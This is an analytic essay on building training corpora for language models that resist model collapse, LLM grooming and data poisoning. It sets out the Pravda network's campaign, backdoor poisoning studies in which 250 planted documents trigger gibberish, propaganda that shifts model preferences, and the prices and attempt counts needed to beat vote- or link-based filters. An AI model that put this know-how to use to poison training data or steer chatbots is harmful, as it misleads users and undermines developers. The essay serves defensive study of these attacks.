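One reason to limit AI text is model collapse, which *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes as the decline of generative models as their training data include more and more output from earlier models. Rare content is especially vulnerable. Suppose one in 1,000 human-written documents explains an unusual repair, and a new model trains on 1,000 documents written by an old model. Even if the old model explains the repair as often as people did, there is a 37 percent chance that none of the 1,000 documents explains it. The new model then can't learn the repair, and neither can any later model trained only on its output.

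Most of the debate in 2026 is about how much human text is needed to prevent collapse. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves for a simplified model that collapse is inevitable if each generation's output completely replaces the human data, but argues that keeping even 1 percent of real data changes the outcome. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a more worrying theoretical result that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. It also concludes that builders can avoid the worst outcomes by adding new data to the old data instead of replacing it. These results are compatible because a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse.

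Synthetic text on the web mostly accumulates alongside human text rather than replacing it, because most old pages stay online. A corpus limited to recent pages would be closer to replacement, which is more dangerous. Synthetic text isn't always harmful, since the best reference set in the *DataComp-LM* test consisted partly of synthetic instructions and answers. Still, Dolezal and colleagues found evidence that AI text makes the web's content less varied in meaning and more positive in tone.

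A similar narrowing can happen without training. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026) reports on Graphite simulations in which AI search systems that relied on AI-written sources became more likely to give the same recommendations.

A page's date is more useful than its readership to dataset builders who want guaranteed human text. Almost everything in a crawl from before 2022 is human-written, whether or not anybody read it. But old crawls contain nothing about later events, so builders need another way to choose among newer pages.

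### When people choose what the next model learns from

Much AI output reaches the web only after a person has picked it. The image generator Midjourney, for instance, offers four versions of a picture, and one training dataset includes only the versions that users chose to enlarge. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens if this selection repeats over many generations of models.

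In their model, people see *K* outputs and choose output *x* with a probability proportional to *e*<sup>*r*(*x*)</sup>, where the reward *r*(*x*) measures how much they like it. The next model learns only from the chosen outputs. As *K* becomes very large, the probability of each output changes in every round to

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) \cdot \frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

Outputs that people like more than average become more common, and the rest become rarer. The average reward rises towards the highest level available at the start, and outputs below that level eventually disappear. Selection alone has the same effect as training the model on ratings.

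Suppose a model writes 90 percent careful explanations and 10 percent witty remarks, and *e*<sup>*r*</sup> is 1 for explanations and 2 for remarks. The ratio of remarks to explanations then doubles each round, from 1:9 to 2:9, 4:9 and so on. The table gives the percentage of witty remarks, and also shows what happens if each round's training data include some of the original human text, which has 10 percent remarks:

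| Round | No human text | One tenth human text | Half human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 18 | 17 | 14 |
| 2 | 31 | 28 | 17 |
| 3 | 47 | 40 | 20 |
| 5 | 78 | 63 | 23 |
| 10 | 99 | 81 | 25 |

Human text limits the drift toward remarks but doesn't eliminate it. Without human text, variety first increases as remarks, the rarer kind, catch up with explanations, and then collapses as explanations vanish. With one tenth human text, explanations survive but still fall from 90 to about 18 percent in the long run. With half human text, the share of remarks settles at 25 percent. Having fewer options to choose from also slows the drift. With four, as on Midjourney, the first round would raise the share of remarks to 15 percent instead of 18.

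Ferbach and colleagues prove that a model trained partly on real data stays within a fixed distance of that data if the outputs people chose make up less than 1/*K* of the training data, where *K* is the number of outputs they choose among. With four to choose among, the limit is a quarter. They tested the theory on small images, using a classifier in place of human choosers. When the classifier favoured aeroplanes, the model ended up producing almost nothing else. When it favoured the images it could classify most confidently, some kinds of image still became more common at the expense of others, even though nobody had preferred any kind. When two thirds of the training images were real, the proportions of each kind stayed roughly even.

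Variety is lost here because people pass over unpopular content, whereas ordinary model collapse can lose rare content by chance, without anyone choosing. Filtering AI text by votes could therefore reduce the loss of rare content while making the loss of unpopular content worse. Voters on question-and-answer sites seem to reward emotional appeal and memorable phrasing more than explicit logic, so the drift could well resemble the one in the example. It should be slower on the real web, where people keep writing new text and most pages are never voted on.

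#### Malicious choosers and changing tastes

The theorem assumes that choosers follow their real preferences. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, studied what happens when a rival company pays some people to choose badly. The model still moves towards what genuine users like if the malicious choosers' taste is positively correlated with theirs. That guarantee fails if the correlation is negative, and adding real data is not enough to restore it.

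In the two-text example without human text, suppose malicious choosers prefer explanations to witty remarks by a factor of 2, while the other choosers prefer remarks by the same factor. Remarks still take over completely if less than a third of choosers are malicious. Their share settles at 80 percent if 40 percent of choosers are malicious, and at 50 percent if half are. If two thirds or more are malicious, remarks die out. A small group of attackers can't reverse the result here, but the example assumes that every choice counts equally and that attackers can't easily multiply their votes.

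Genuine tastes can also shift as people get used to what models write. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) finds that this shift changes where repeated training on model output settles, and that preferences may drift and variety may collapse. To counter this, it proposes choosing carefully which real data to mix in and how much.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is an unusually clear case of text made for machines. In February 2024 the French government agency VIGINUM exposed the network, a group of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda in many European languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual language model, reports that the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. Its main purpose was apparently to flood the training data of language models, a tactic known as LLM grooming, rather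 than to reach human readers.

The paper cites a 2025 audit by Sadeghi and Blachez, in which ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their responses. That rate depends heavily on the questions asked. A chatbot may often repeat obscure claims that only the network discusses when asked about them, yet almost never repeat them in ordinary use.

The rate also doesn't distinguish between claims a model learned during training and claims a chatbot found through live search while answering. Auditors could separate the two by asking the same questions with search switched off, or by using claims that first appeared after the model's training data ended. The difference matters to corpus builders because a pretraining filter can't change what a chatbot finds through live search.

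A model learns about a narrow subject from the few pages that cover it, and the network could supply most of the pages about a claim it had invented. It could therefore affect what a model learns about that claim, even though its 3.6 million articles would equal only 0.0014 percent of the 252.6 billion web documents with which *Olmo 3* began.

A filter that required human visitors would probably exclude most of these articles, but also many honest small sites. The two lowest PageRank tiers in Visokay and colleagues' data include a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. Comparing a site's output with its audience would separate the two kinds of site better. The network's articles average about 19,000 per site in a year, or 52 a day, across 190 sites, while typical domains in the two lowest tiers have between 9 and 28 pages in a crawl. He and Govindan found a similar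 pattern in a group of 18 AI-dominated sites with one advertising account, which together had over 290,000 posts. Some archives and library catalogues also have many pages and few visitors, so a high ratio of pages to visitors should lead to a closer check instead of automatic removal.

Once somebody has exposed a network of sites, using a blocklist is simpler than filtering by readership. The TildeOpen team removed domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network's, and also filtered its own Russian data by topic. Readership data would be most useful before a network is exposed, when its sites are publishing thousands of articles but are not yet on a blocklist.

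## Estimating how easily the signal can be faked

A filter that required human readers would keep out a network like Pravda only if the network's operators could not afford to fake those readers. Corpus builders can estimate the cost of faking a signal before they adopt it, because sellers of votes, stars and links advertise their prices.

Suppose an attacker wants *D* documents in the corpus. Writing and publishing each one costs *b*, and each has a chance *s* of getting past the crawler and the other filters. The readership filter requires *u* units of signal per document, such as votes, which cost *p* each. If a share *v* of the bought units escapes detection, the expected cost is

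$$C = \frac{D}{s}\left(b + \frac{u \cdot p}{v}\right)$$

The fractions *v* and *s* both account for losses to detection. If a platform removes 90 percent of bought votes, *v* is 0.1 and the attacker has to buy ten votes for each one that lasts. If half of the planted documents disappear before the crawl or fail another filter, *s* is 0.5 and the total cost doubles. The formula ignores the attacker's working time and any accounts the platform closes, so real costs are higher.

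### How many documents an attacker needs

Data poisoning means planting documents in training data to change how a model behaves. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions found that a roughly fixed number of documents is enough, even though training corpora grow with model size. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. These taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase and to behave normally otherwise.

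The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents and failed with 100. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the attack was no less effective on them. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training tokens. The team trained every configuration three times, so the results are unlikely to be due to chance.

The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on 260 billion tokens, less than a twentieth of the *Olmo 3* corpus, and the result may not extend to the largest models. The team also added the documents directly to the training data, whereas an outsider's documents would first have to be crawled and pass the filters. In a related test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the planted behaviour.

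Shifting a model's opinions may take many more documents than planting a response to a secret phrase. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included short texts favouring one company over a rival. When these texts made up 0.001 percent of the tokens (about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of the length the team used), the largest model preferred the favoured company in 63.7 percent of comparisons, against 52.5 percent for a model trained without them. After instruction tuning, the difference fell from 11.2 points to 2.3, and the remaining difference could be noise because the test had only a few dozen questions.

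For a corpus builder, 250 is therefore a cautious value for *D*, because it applies to an attack that needs very little text. An attacker with other aims might need far more.

### What votes, stars and links cost

Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) collected sellers' advertised prices on November 2, 2026. A Reddit upvote cost 2 cents and a new account cost about 9 cents. GitHub stars cost between 10 cents and $2 each in July 2024, according to He and colleagues.

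The best figure for the cost of faking links comes from *Tranco* (2018), in which Le Pochat, Van Goethem and colleagues bought links to their own test site until it entered the Majestic Million, a ranking of websites by how many different networks link to them. They spent $500 in total.

The table uses these prices and assumes that text costs nothing and no document or purchased unit is removed. The last column uses the Pravda network's 2024 output, 3.6 million articles on about 190 sites, as an example of a bulk campaign.

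| Requirement | Price | 250 documents | 3.6 million documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 votes per page | $0.02 per vote | $15 | $216,000 |
| 100 votes per page | $0.02 per vote | $500 | $7.2 million |
| 5 stars per project, one document in each | $0.10–2.00 per star | $125–2,500 | $1.8–36 million |
| A place in a link-based site ranking | $500 per site | $500 (one site) | $95,000 (190 sites) |

Meeting WebText's threshold of 3 karma would cost a small attacker about $15. If Reddit detected and removed 90 percent of the bought votes, the attacker would have to buy ten times as many, for $150. Reddit would have to remove 99.985 percent to raise the cost to $100,000 by detection alone.

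Vote thresholds are much better at discouraging bulk campaigns. At 100 votes per page, the Pravda network would have needed 360 million votes, and buying that many would be hard to hide. Scoring whole sites removes most of this protection, because an attacker pays once per site and can then publish any number of pages there. GitHub stars have the same weakness because they apply to whole projects.

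The table leaves out some costs that are larger than the price of the votes. One seller charges $15 for a post from an established Reddit account, so 250 posts would cost $3,750. Star merchants also set minimum orders of 20 to 100 stars, so a threshold of 5 stars is no cheaper to pass than one of 20. The cheapest order on He and colleagues' list costs $2.40, or $600 for 250 projects.

These totals are rough. An advertised price doesn't show that the seller delivers or that the votes last, and the link figure comes from a single purchase eight years ago. But even if a small attack cost 100 times the estimate, a company or a government could still afford it.

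### Fake stars on GitHub

The most thorough measurement of a faked signal is He and colleagues' study of GitHub stars, published in final form at the software-engineering conference ICSE in 2026. The team searched public records of 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024 for two patterns.

The low-activity pattern identifies accounts that starred a single project and took at most one other action, in the same project on the same day. This pattern accounted for 1.06 million suspected fake stars.

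In the lockstep pattern, groups of accounts repeatedly star the same projects at about the same time. A group had to contain at least 50 accounts and 10 projects, and each project had to receive stars from at least 25 accounts (half the minimum group size) within 30 days. Sellers find this pattern hard to avoid because they reuse accounts and promise quick delivery. The pattern accounted for 4.93 million stars.

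Together the patterns flagged 6.0 million stars in 26,254 projects. Some of these projects had probably not bought any stars, since fake accounts also star famous projects to look normal. So the team kept only projects that met two conditions. In at least one month, the project had to have more than 50 suspected fake stars, making up more than half of the stars it received that month. Suspected fake stars also had to make up more than a tenth of its all-time total. That left 18,617 projects with 3.81 million suspected fake stars, about 1.2 percent of all stars in the period.

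The overall share understates the problem for anyone who selects by stars, because the fakes were concentrated in projects that looked popular. In July 2024, the worst month, about one in six projects that gained at least 50 stars had a fake-star campaign.

#### How well the detection works

To see how much the patterns miss, the team checked their tool against a malware campaign that other investigators had already exposed. The tool found 81 percent of the campaign's 847 projects and 76 percent of its 15,672 accounts.

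False alarms are harder to measure because nobody outside GitHub can check whether a particular star is genuine. The team instead counted how many flagged projects and accounts had since disappeared from the site. By January 2025, 90 percent of the projects with campaigns were gone, compared with 5 percent of a random sample of projects with at least 50 stars. For accounts, the figures were 57 and 3.5 percent.

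The project figure is strong evidence that the flagged projects were bad, but weaker evidence that their stars were fake. Many of the projects had names suggesting pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and GitHub could have removed those for reasons other than fake stars. The account figure is better evidence of fake stars, although 43 percent of the accounts were still on GitHub.

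The tool also ignores any project with fewer than 50 suspected stars, and the malware campaign used to test it included only projects above that number. The study therefore can't show how often people buy the few stars needed to pass a threshold of 5 or 10.

#### A short promotional effect

Buying stars did little to attract real ones. In He and colleagues' statistical model, a 1 percent rise in a project's fake stars was associated with 0.07 percent more real stars the next month, 0.03 percent more the month after, and slightly fewer from then on. A 1 percent rise in real stars was associated with 0.36 percent more real stars the next month, about five times the increase associated with fake ones. These are correlations, though, and careless developers may be both more likely to buy stars and more likely to lose users.

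This finding is less reassuring for a corpus builder than for GitHub's users, because bought stars can lift a project over a filter's threshold without attracting a single developer. It helps more that most projects with campaigns were active for less than ten days, so a builder who collected code months later would find many of them gone.

### Vote manipulation on Reddit

People who manipulate Reddit in 2026 often do so to influence chatbots. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026), published in June by the news site 404 Media, reports on r/biohackers, a forum about supplements and experimental drugs. Its moderators banned new posts about peptides and hormone therapy because, they said, companies selling them had been secretly posting there so that chatbots would pick up their claims. Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop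 With Its Own AI* (2026) describes the same kind of stealth marketing across the site.

By mid-2026, Reddit was revoking nearly 2 million fake votes a day and blocking 23 million daily views of spam, according to PPC Land. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views* that the site also stops about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day. Reddit says it checks accounts for warning signs at sign-up, then uses language models to look for coordinated behaviour that older systems missed.

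These numbers don't measure how many fake votes remain. If Reddit caught 99 percent of fake votes, about 20,000 a day would still get through, enough to give 3 votes each to over 6,000 links. An archive that records scores soon after posting would also keep votes that Reddit later revokes.

#### Checking for humans

In March 2026 Reddit announced labels for permitted bots, continued removal of spam, better tools for reporting suspected bots, and human verification for some accounts, according to PPC Land. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that Reddit will ask only accounts that show signs of automation to verify, so most users will never be asked. Those accounts can verify with a passkey or a face scan on their own device, and Reddit may restrict any that fail.

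According to chief executive Steve Huffman's announcement in Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026), Reddit wants to know that a human runs the account, but not who that human is. This protects anonymity but allows a sybil attack, in which one party controls many accounts, because a person who passes the check for each account still looks like many people. The check also doesn't stop real people from selling their votes.

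Some manipulation doesn't need fake votes. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI-written personas on the debate forum r/changemyview for about four months. Novaknown reports that the personas posted 1,783 comments and received 137 awards from users who said the comments had changed their minds. Those awards were genuine, so a system that detects fake votes would not have removed them.

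#### Search answers and pretraining

The companies on r/biohackers were trying to influence search and chatbot answers, which are a much easier target than pretraining. A chatbot that searches the web may repeat a new post soon after it appears, and the company can check whether the post worked. A post can't have an effect through pretraining until the next model is trained, and the company would struggle to tell whether its posts had made any difference. The campaigns therefore don't show that anyone has changed a model's training or tried to.

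They do show that companies will pay to shape what Reddit appears to recommend, and the resulting content can end up in a training corpus without anyone intending it. A filter based on votes would score a promoted post about a peptide as well received. As with the Pravda network, the risk is greatest on narrow subjects.

### Rankings of popular sites

Le Pochat and colleagues tested whether outsiders could manipulate four widely used rankings of popular sites. Majestic ranked sites by links, while the others used visits or the lookups that computers make to find a site's address. The team got test sites into three of the four rankings. In the ranking by Alexa, an Amazon subsidiary, a single faked visit was sometimes enough to enter the top million, and one test site rose to rank 28,798. The company behind the fourth ranking counted the fake visitors on its dashboard, but the test site had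 not appeared in its ranking by the end of the test.

The lower end of a traffic ranking is the easiest to fake, because a site there needs very little traffic to overtake its neighbours. Alexa warned that positions below 100,000 were not statistically meaningful. A threshold low enough to include small honest sites is therefore also easy to pass by faking traffic, and raising it enough to make faking hard would remove most of those sites.

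Manipulation can also last after the payments stop: the site with bought links kept its place in Majestic's ranking for over two months after the team stopped buying them. Instead of buying links, attackers can buy a domain that already has a reputation, though in 2018 popular unused domains could cost more than $1,000.

The team responded with Tranco, which at the time averaged all four rankings over 30 days. An attacker who wanted the same position would have to manipulate all four equally, which quadruples the effort. This is an improvement, but it only raises a $500 cost to $2,000. Averaging adds up the costs of faking each signal, so a combination of several cheap signals is still fairly cheap to fake. Search engines have had to develop stronger defences against bought links.

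### Whether a threshold raises the cost or marks the targets

A readership threshold forces attackers who publish their own pages to supply the readers too. Attackers can avoid this extra work by adding text to a page that already has readers.

Graf and colleagues studied this risk for public comment sections, using simulations so as not to harm real sites. They estimated the chance that a planted comment would end up in a training corpus:

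| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes the *Olmo 3* filters | 5.5% |
| All three | 0.13% |

At that rate, getting 250 comments into the corpus would take about 190,000 attempts. Allowing for uncertainty, the team estimates between 100,000 and a million, which they consider feasible with automated posting. The true rate may be lower because some sites block automated comments. The documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, much longer than these comments, so 250 comments might not have the same effect.

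Filters that judge only the text offer uneven protection against poisoned documents. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found that one standard set of filtering rules accepted some of these documents more often than their clean versions.

If a builder added a readership threshold that one page in 100 passes, an attacker who chose pages blindly would need about 19 million attempts instead of 190,000. But vote counts and site rankings are public, so an attacker could use them to target only pages that pass, and would then need no more attempts than before. Keeping the signal private, as a search engine can with its click data, would help only a little, because anyone can guess many of the most-read sites.

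Popular pages may still be harder to abuse because more people notice and report spam on them and some have active moderators. How much this helps depends on how often someone removes the spam before a crawler copies the page.

The threshold gives more protection when the signal belongs to the planted text itself. Dolma's Reddit rule used each comment's own score, so a new comment could not benefit from the popularity of its thread. Votes on a link or visits to a page cover everything on the page, including what strangers add later. Builders could reduce this risk by removing comments during text extraction, one of the defences Graf and colleagues suggest, but this would also remove useful discussions.

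Sampling weights can make the problem worse. If repeating a poisoned document in training works about as well as adding a new one, giving popular pages a weight of 10 would reduce the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs from 250 to 25. At 3 votes per page and two cents per vote, the votes would cost $1.50.

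## Applying what search engines learned from fighting spam

Search engines have defended their rankings against faked signals for more than two decades. Early on, some site owners filled their pages with thousands of extra search terms, often in text visitors couldn't see. Links were harder to fake because they came from other people's pages, but spammers soon built their own pages to supply them. A corpus builder who adds links or votes as signals to a content classifier can expect similar attacks and reuse some of the defences.

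### How a link farm works

PageRank gives every page a small starting score, even if nothing links to it. With the usual damping of 0.85 and *N* pages on the web, an unlinked page scores 0.15/*N*. In a link farm, an attacker creates many such pages and passes their scores to one target. *Link Spam Alliances* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) proved that the best arrangement is for the helper pages to link only to the target and for the target to link only to them.

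Suppose a farm has 1,000 helpers and no links from outside. If *T* is the target's score and *H* is the score of each helper, then

$$H = \frac{0.15}{N} + \frac{0.85\,T}{1000}, \qquad T = \frac{0.15}{N} + 0.85 \cdot 1000 \cdot H$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

$$T = \frac{0.85 \cdot 1000 + 1}{(1 + 0.85)\,N} = \frac{851}{1.85\,N} \approx \frac{460}{N}$$

This score is about 3,000 times that of an unlinked page. If the target linked to nothing, it would reach only about 128/*N*, so the links back multiply its score by 3.6 without adding any pages. Hopcroft and Sheldon note in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time* (2008) that a page can often triple or quadruple its PageRank with a single partner page.

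Spammers can gain more by cooperating. If the owners of two such farms link their targets to each other and remove the links back to the helpers, each target's score reaches 851/*N*. The total score of the two farms stays the same, but less of it ends up on the helpers, where it is useless to the spammers.

A link farm works because each new page starts with a small score of its own. A vote count has the same weakness if every new account gets a full vote.

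HITS, another early ranking method, was even easier to exploit because it gave pages credit for linking to good pages, which any site owner can do. *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense* (Farach-Colton et al., 2018) cites a report that spam had made HITS unusable by 2007. A readership signal should leave out anything an author can do alone, such as replying to their own post.

### Counting hosts instead of pages

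Pages cost almost nothing to create, but domains and hosting cost money, so scoring hosts instead of pages makes an attack more expensive. If all 1,000 helper pages are on one host, and the graph keeps only one link from one host to another, they count as a single helper. The target host's score is then (0.85 + 1)/(1.85*N*) = 1/*N*, where *N* is now the number of hosts. To get back to 460/*N*, the attacker needs 1,000 hosts.

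However, anyone who owns a domain can create unlimited host names under it for free. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) gives the example of thousands of host names made from phrases about camera cases, all leading to the same internet address. Counting registered domains instead of hosts prevents this, but it also treats all the independent blogs on a shared platform as one site.

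If a domain costs $10 a year (an illustrative figure), 1,000 domains cost $10,000. The attacker can spread this cost over every page on the target host, so it is $40 per page for 250 pages but one cent per page for a million. A filter that uses host scores therefore also needs to limit how much text each host can contribute.

### How TrustRank works

A rich attacker can still buy domains. TrustRank addresses this by removing the starting score from every site except a few that a person has checked. It relies on the observation that good sites seldom link to spam. Gyöngyi and colleagues tested it on the index of the search engine AltaVista from August 2003:

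1. They grouped several billion pages into 31 million sites and kept at most one link from each site to any other.
2. They ran PageRank with all links reversed. This gives high scores to sites from which a surfer can reach many others.
3. From the top 25,000 sites, they removed those missing from the major web directories, which left about 7,900. Spam was common near the top because some spammers had copied an entire web directory to attract links or raise their scores.
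4. One of the researchers examined the first 1,250 sites and accepted 178 as seeds. A seed had to be free of spam and have a clearly identifiable owner, such as a university, a government body or a company, because such sites were less likely to deteriorate.
5. They ran PageRank again with the links in their normal direction, but let the random surfer jump only to seeds.

The trust score of a site *v* is

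$$TR(v) = 0.15 \cdot s(v) + 0.85 \sum_{u \to v} \frac{TR(u)}{L(u)}$$

where *s*(*v*) is 1/178 for a seed and 0 for any other site, and *L*(*u*) is the number of sites that *u* links to. Trust fades quickly with distance. A site with a score of 0.01 and ten links passes 0.00085 along each. If a site that receives only this amount also has ten links, it passes on about 0.00007 along each.

A link farm with no links from outside gets a score of exactly zero, because a surfer who starts from the seeds never reaches it. If outside links do bring in some trust, let λ be the sum of each linking site's score divided by its number of links. The target can then score at most

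$$\frac{0.85\,\lambda}{1 - 0.85^2} \approx 3.06\,\lambda$$

whether the farm has one helper or a million.

#### How well it worked

To evaluate the scores, the team divided all sites into 20 groups by PageRank, each with 5 percent of the total PageRank, and sampled 50 sites from each. They could judge 748 of the 1,000 sites, and 135 of those (18 percent) were spam. Almost a fifth of the sites in the second-highest PageRank group were spam, as were half of those in the ninth and tenth. When the team ranked the sites by TrustRank instead and split them into groups of the same sizes, the top five groups contained virtually no spam.

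This result is good for a search engine, which mostly needs its first results to be clean, but TrustRank would have been a poor filter for a corpus. Keeping only the top ten groups would have reduced the share of spam in the sample from 18 to 14 percent while losing 45 percent of the good sites. About 13 million sites, or 43 percent of the index, had no incoming links and got a trust score of zero, whether they were good or bad.

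The evaluation also depended on one person's judgment, and its sample contained far more prominent sites than a random sample would. Still, the evaluation suggests using a low trust score as a reason to check a site rather than to exclude it.

### Ways around TrustRank

The choice of seeds determines which parts of the web can receive trust. A good site gets none if no seed links to it, directly or through other sites. Gyöngyi and colleagues could not evaluate 43 sites in their sample, mainly East Asian ones, partly because they lacked translations. A team choosing seeds would probably have similar difficulty and favour languages it can read. Builders can reduce this bias by having speakers of each language choose separate seeds, and by covering many subjects. *Topical TrustRank* is a variant that accounts for page topics.

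Relying on a few seeds also makes a link from any of them very valuable. Each of the 178 seeds has a trust score of at least 0.15/178. If a seed links to 100 sites, each link contributes a λ of about 0.0000084, which is 261/*N* in a graph of 31 million sites. With one helper, a target could turn this into about 800/*N*, more than it would get from 1,000 helpers under ordinary PageRank.

An attacker can try to buy such a link or post it on an unmoderated message board. They can also set up a honey pot, a site that offers something useful, such as copies of software manuals, along with hidden links to spam. Other people link to the manuals in good faith, and the hidden links pass that trust on to the spam.

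Attackers can also buy an expired domain, which comes with the links its previous owner earned. Practical Ecommerce reports that such domains often keep their influence in search. Its examples, taken from Google's rules, include casinos on former school domains and medical products on former nonprofit domains. A seed domain with a stable owner is less likely to expire, but the many sites it links to may be less stable.

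Corpus builders can use old crawls to count links to a school's site in favor of the school's old pages, and reset the domain's reputation to zero when its content changes completely. They would need a way to tell a new owner from a redesign, and some honest sites would lose their reputation by mistake.

### Which scores can resist fake accounts

A 2005 theorem by Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman shows why trusted starting points are necessary. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, gives the main definitions. A score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links and not on which node is which, and rank-sybilproof if no node can overtake another by creating fake nodes. Apart from trivial cases, such as giving every node the same score, no symmetric score is rank-sybilproof, even if the attacker can add only one fake node.

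Farach-Colton and colleagues give a short argument for a related result. Suppose an attacker copies the entire web, including its links. A formula based only on links can't be used to distinguish the copy from the original. A symmetric formula must give both the same total score, so the attacker gets half of the combined score without capturing any real pages.

The result covers PageRank, harmonic, betweenness and Katz centralities, and simple vote counts in which every account has one vote. Adjusting the formula can't make any of them rank-sybilproof. They can still differ in how weak they are in practice, because even a gain of one place counts as a failure under the theorem's definition. Hopcroft and Sheldon call this definition very strong and instead calculate how much damage fake nodes can do. They find that the damage is limited if new nodes get little or no starting score.

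Scores that start from a trusted node can pass the stricter test. PathRank, which uses the shortest path from that node, is rank-sybilproof. Max-flow measures how much trust can flow from the trusted node to each other node. Fake nodes can't raise an attacker's own max-flow score, but Loiseau states that the method is not rank-sybilproof, while Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) state in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that it is.

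A small example supports Loiseau. An attacker receives 5 units of trust and passes them through an outgoing link to a rival, who gets 1 more from elsewhere, for a total of 6. The attacker then moves the link to a fake node that receives no trust. The rival drops to 1, and the attacker moves ahead with 5.

#### Why passing the test isn't enough for a corpus

The theorem is about an attacker trying to overtake someone, as in a search ranking. A corpus filter with a threshold admits every node that scores above it, so an attacker gains from having many nodes just over the threshold, even if none of them overtakes anyone. Stannat and colleagues therefore add up the scores of all the attacker's nodes. They note that max-flow doesn't limit this total, because the attacker can keep adding fake nodes, even though none can score higher than the attacker's own node. PathRank has the same problem, because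 an attacker close to the trusted node can link to any number of fake nodes that are almost as close.

TrustRank limits the combined score of all the sites in a farm to 0.85λ/0.15, or about 5.67λ, however the attacker arranges the links. With a threshold of τ, at most 5.67λ/τ of them can pass. Combined with a limit on pages per site, this also limits how many documents the attacker can place on farm sites.

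The same principle can apply to votes if accounts vouch for one another. If a builder caps the votes that can pass along each link between accounts, the influence of a group of fake accounts depends on how many real users vouch for it, not on how many accounts it contains.

#### The price of relying on trust

A ranking that gives scores only to trusted sites would be impossible to spam, but it would ignore nearly all of the web. TrustRank is less extreme, but any method that starts from a trusted site exaggerates the importance of that site and the sites around it. Farach-Colton and colleagues study a variant that they say Google used. It runs PageRank separately from several trusted starting points and keeps each site's lowest score, which removes most of the exaggeration. The calculation also identifies the sites most valuable to an attacker, so a builder knows which ones to check first.

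They prove that this variant can be both accurate and resistant to spam, but the proof doesn't cover the usual settings. For a graph of 13.9 million hosts, like the one Badoni and colleagues used, the guarantee of accuracy requires the surfer to jump at most once in about 5,000 steps instead of the usual once in seven. The guarantee against spam weakens as jumps become rarer. The variant may work better in practice than the proof guarantees, but a builder would have to test that.

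### Labels, penalties and secret signals

In 2005 Google, Yahoo and Microsoft agreed on a simpler defence for comment sections. A site can add a nofollow label to a link to ask search engines not to count it as an endorsement. Blogs and forums began adding the label to every link visitors posted, so spammers gained less from posting there.

A corpus builder would do better to count nofollow links that editors have reviewed and ignore those in unmoderated comments. Wikipedia adds the nofollow label to its links to outside sites, so a builder who ignored all nofollow links would lose Wikipedia's citations as a signal.

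Google also requires site owners to label paid links and can lower the ranking of sites that trade in unlabelled ones. Its 2012 Penguin update demoted sites that had used link schemes. Since 2016, Penguin has mostly ignored bad links instead of demoting the sites they point to.

Ignoring bad links is safer than penalizing the site they point to, because the site's owner may not be responsible for them. If bought links can lower a site's ranking, a competitor can buy them to harm the site. A corpus filter that deleted every page with suspicious votes would similarly let a company remove a critical article from future training data by buying fake votes for it. It would also remove the famous GitHub projects that fake accounts star to look genuine. Subtracting the suspicious votes and judging the page on the rest avoids both problems.

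Links also did little to stop content farms, sites that published large numbers of shallow articles to match popular searches. In 2011 Google responded with Panda, an update that judged the quality of a site's content. Search engines thus came to use both links and content. Links have done poorly at finding good training text, but they may still help catch spam. Ostendorff cites a 2007 study by Castillo and colleagues in which features of the link graph identified web spam better than content alone.

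Google's click data are harder to manipulate because outsiders can't see them. An attacker can pay people to click on a result, but Google's Navboost system counts those clicks alongside 13 months of clicks from real users, and the attacker can't see the totals. This protection is weakest for rare searches, where a few dozen clicks may be most of the evidence. Secrecy will also weaken somewhat if competitors receive the click data that the antitrust court has ordered Google to share.

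### Google's rules on mass-produced content

In March 2024 Google added rules against three practices that had become more common. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) lists them as expired domain abuse, scaled content abuse and site reputation abuse. All three use reputation or volume to get poor pages into search results.

Scaled content abuse means publishing many pages, including AI-generated ones, mainly to manipulate rankings. According to Search Engine Journal, this policy replaced an older one on "spammy auto-generated content". The new name refers to the number of pages rather than how they were made. This change is useful to corpus builders because thousands of similar pages remain visible in a crawl even when an AI-text detector misses them.

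Google defines expired domain abuse as buying an old domain and reusing it primarily to manipulate rankings with content of little or no value, so a new owner can still publish something useful there. A corpus builder can make the same distinction by discarding the domain's old reputation and scoring the new pages with a content classifier.

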